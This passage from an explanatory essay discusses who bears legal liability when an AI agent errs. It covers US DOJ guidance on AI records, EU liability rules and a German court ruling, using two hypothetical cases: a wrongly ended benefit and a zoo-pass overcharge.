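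Current US rules focus more on records than on readable reasoning. In a memo on December 3, 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI did and what people instructed, decided and warned about. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo creates no new legal duties. However, the memo does ask prosecutors to assess whether a company can justify "zero data retention", where the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. Companies often choose this to protect privacy, so they may now have to weigh that benefit against the loss of evidence.

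State laws leave a similar gap because they require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep particular evidence, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Keeping records would preserve the inputs an investigator needs to run the case again, though it wouldn't recover reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

### Who answers for the mistake

Suppose the woman's "income" was a transfer from her own savings, and the office ended her support by mistake. The officer, the office and the developer might each have prevented it. A sensible starting point is to hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake.

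| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it most easily |
|---|---|
| The agent often counts transfers as income and doesn't list this as an assumption | The developer |
| The officer had five minutes for each report and no access to the bank records | The office |
| The officer had the records, the time and the woman's explanation, but approved the report unread | The officer |

European law puts most of the responsibility on organizations. The AI Act gives duties to providers and deployers but not to the individual officer. Under the GDPR, the office is responsible for the decision, as Uber was for the accounts it closed. If the office uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose that the agent's developer didn't intend, the office can also take on the provider's duties.

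Developers are harder to hold liable. From December 9, 2026, EU countries are due to apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless. But the rules cover harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses such as missed housing support. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that US law needs to change to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Stricter liability for developers would have the advantage of depending less on anyone's ability to read an agent's reasoning.

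*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, which the court treated as an expression of Google's own business. The court rejected a defense that AI companies sometimes use, that users know AI makes mistakes and can check its output. A court might be less sympathetic to someone who chose an agent, wrote its instructions and approved its work, but it should still matter whether that person could have checked the work. A warning to verify the zoo's prices would have done little to help the parent, because the prices were right.

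The woman shouldn't have to find out which of the three was at fault before she gets her support back. The office made the decision and has the records, so it should correct the mistake first and then recover its costs from the developer if their contract allows. The parent has no office to complain to. If they buy the pass, they'll probably bear the extra $20, since people are unlikely to sue over that amount even if they discover the mistake.
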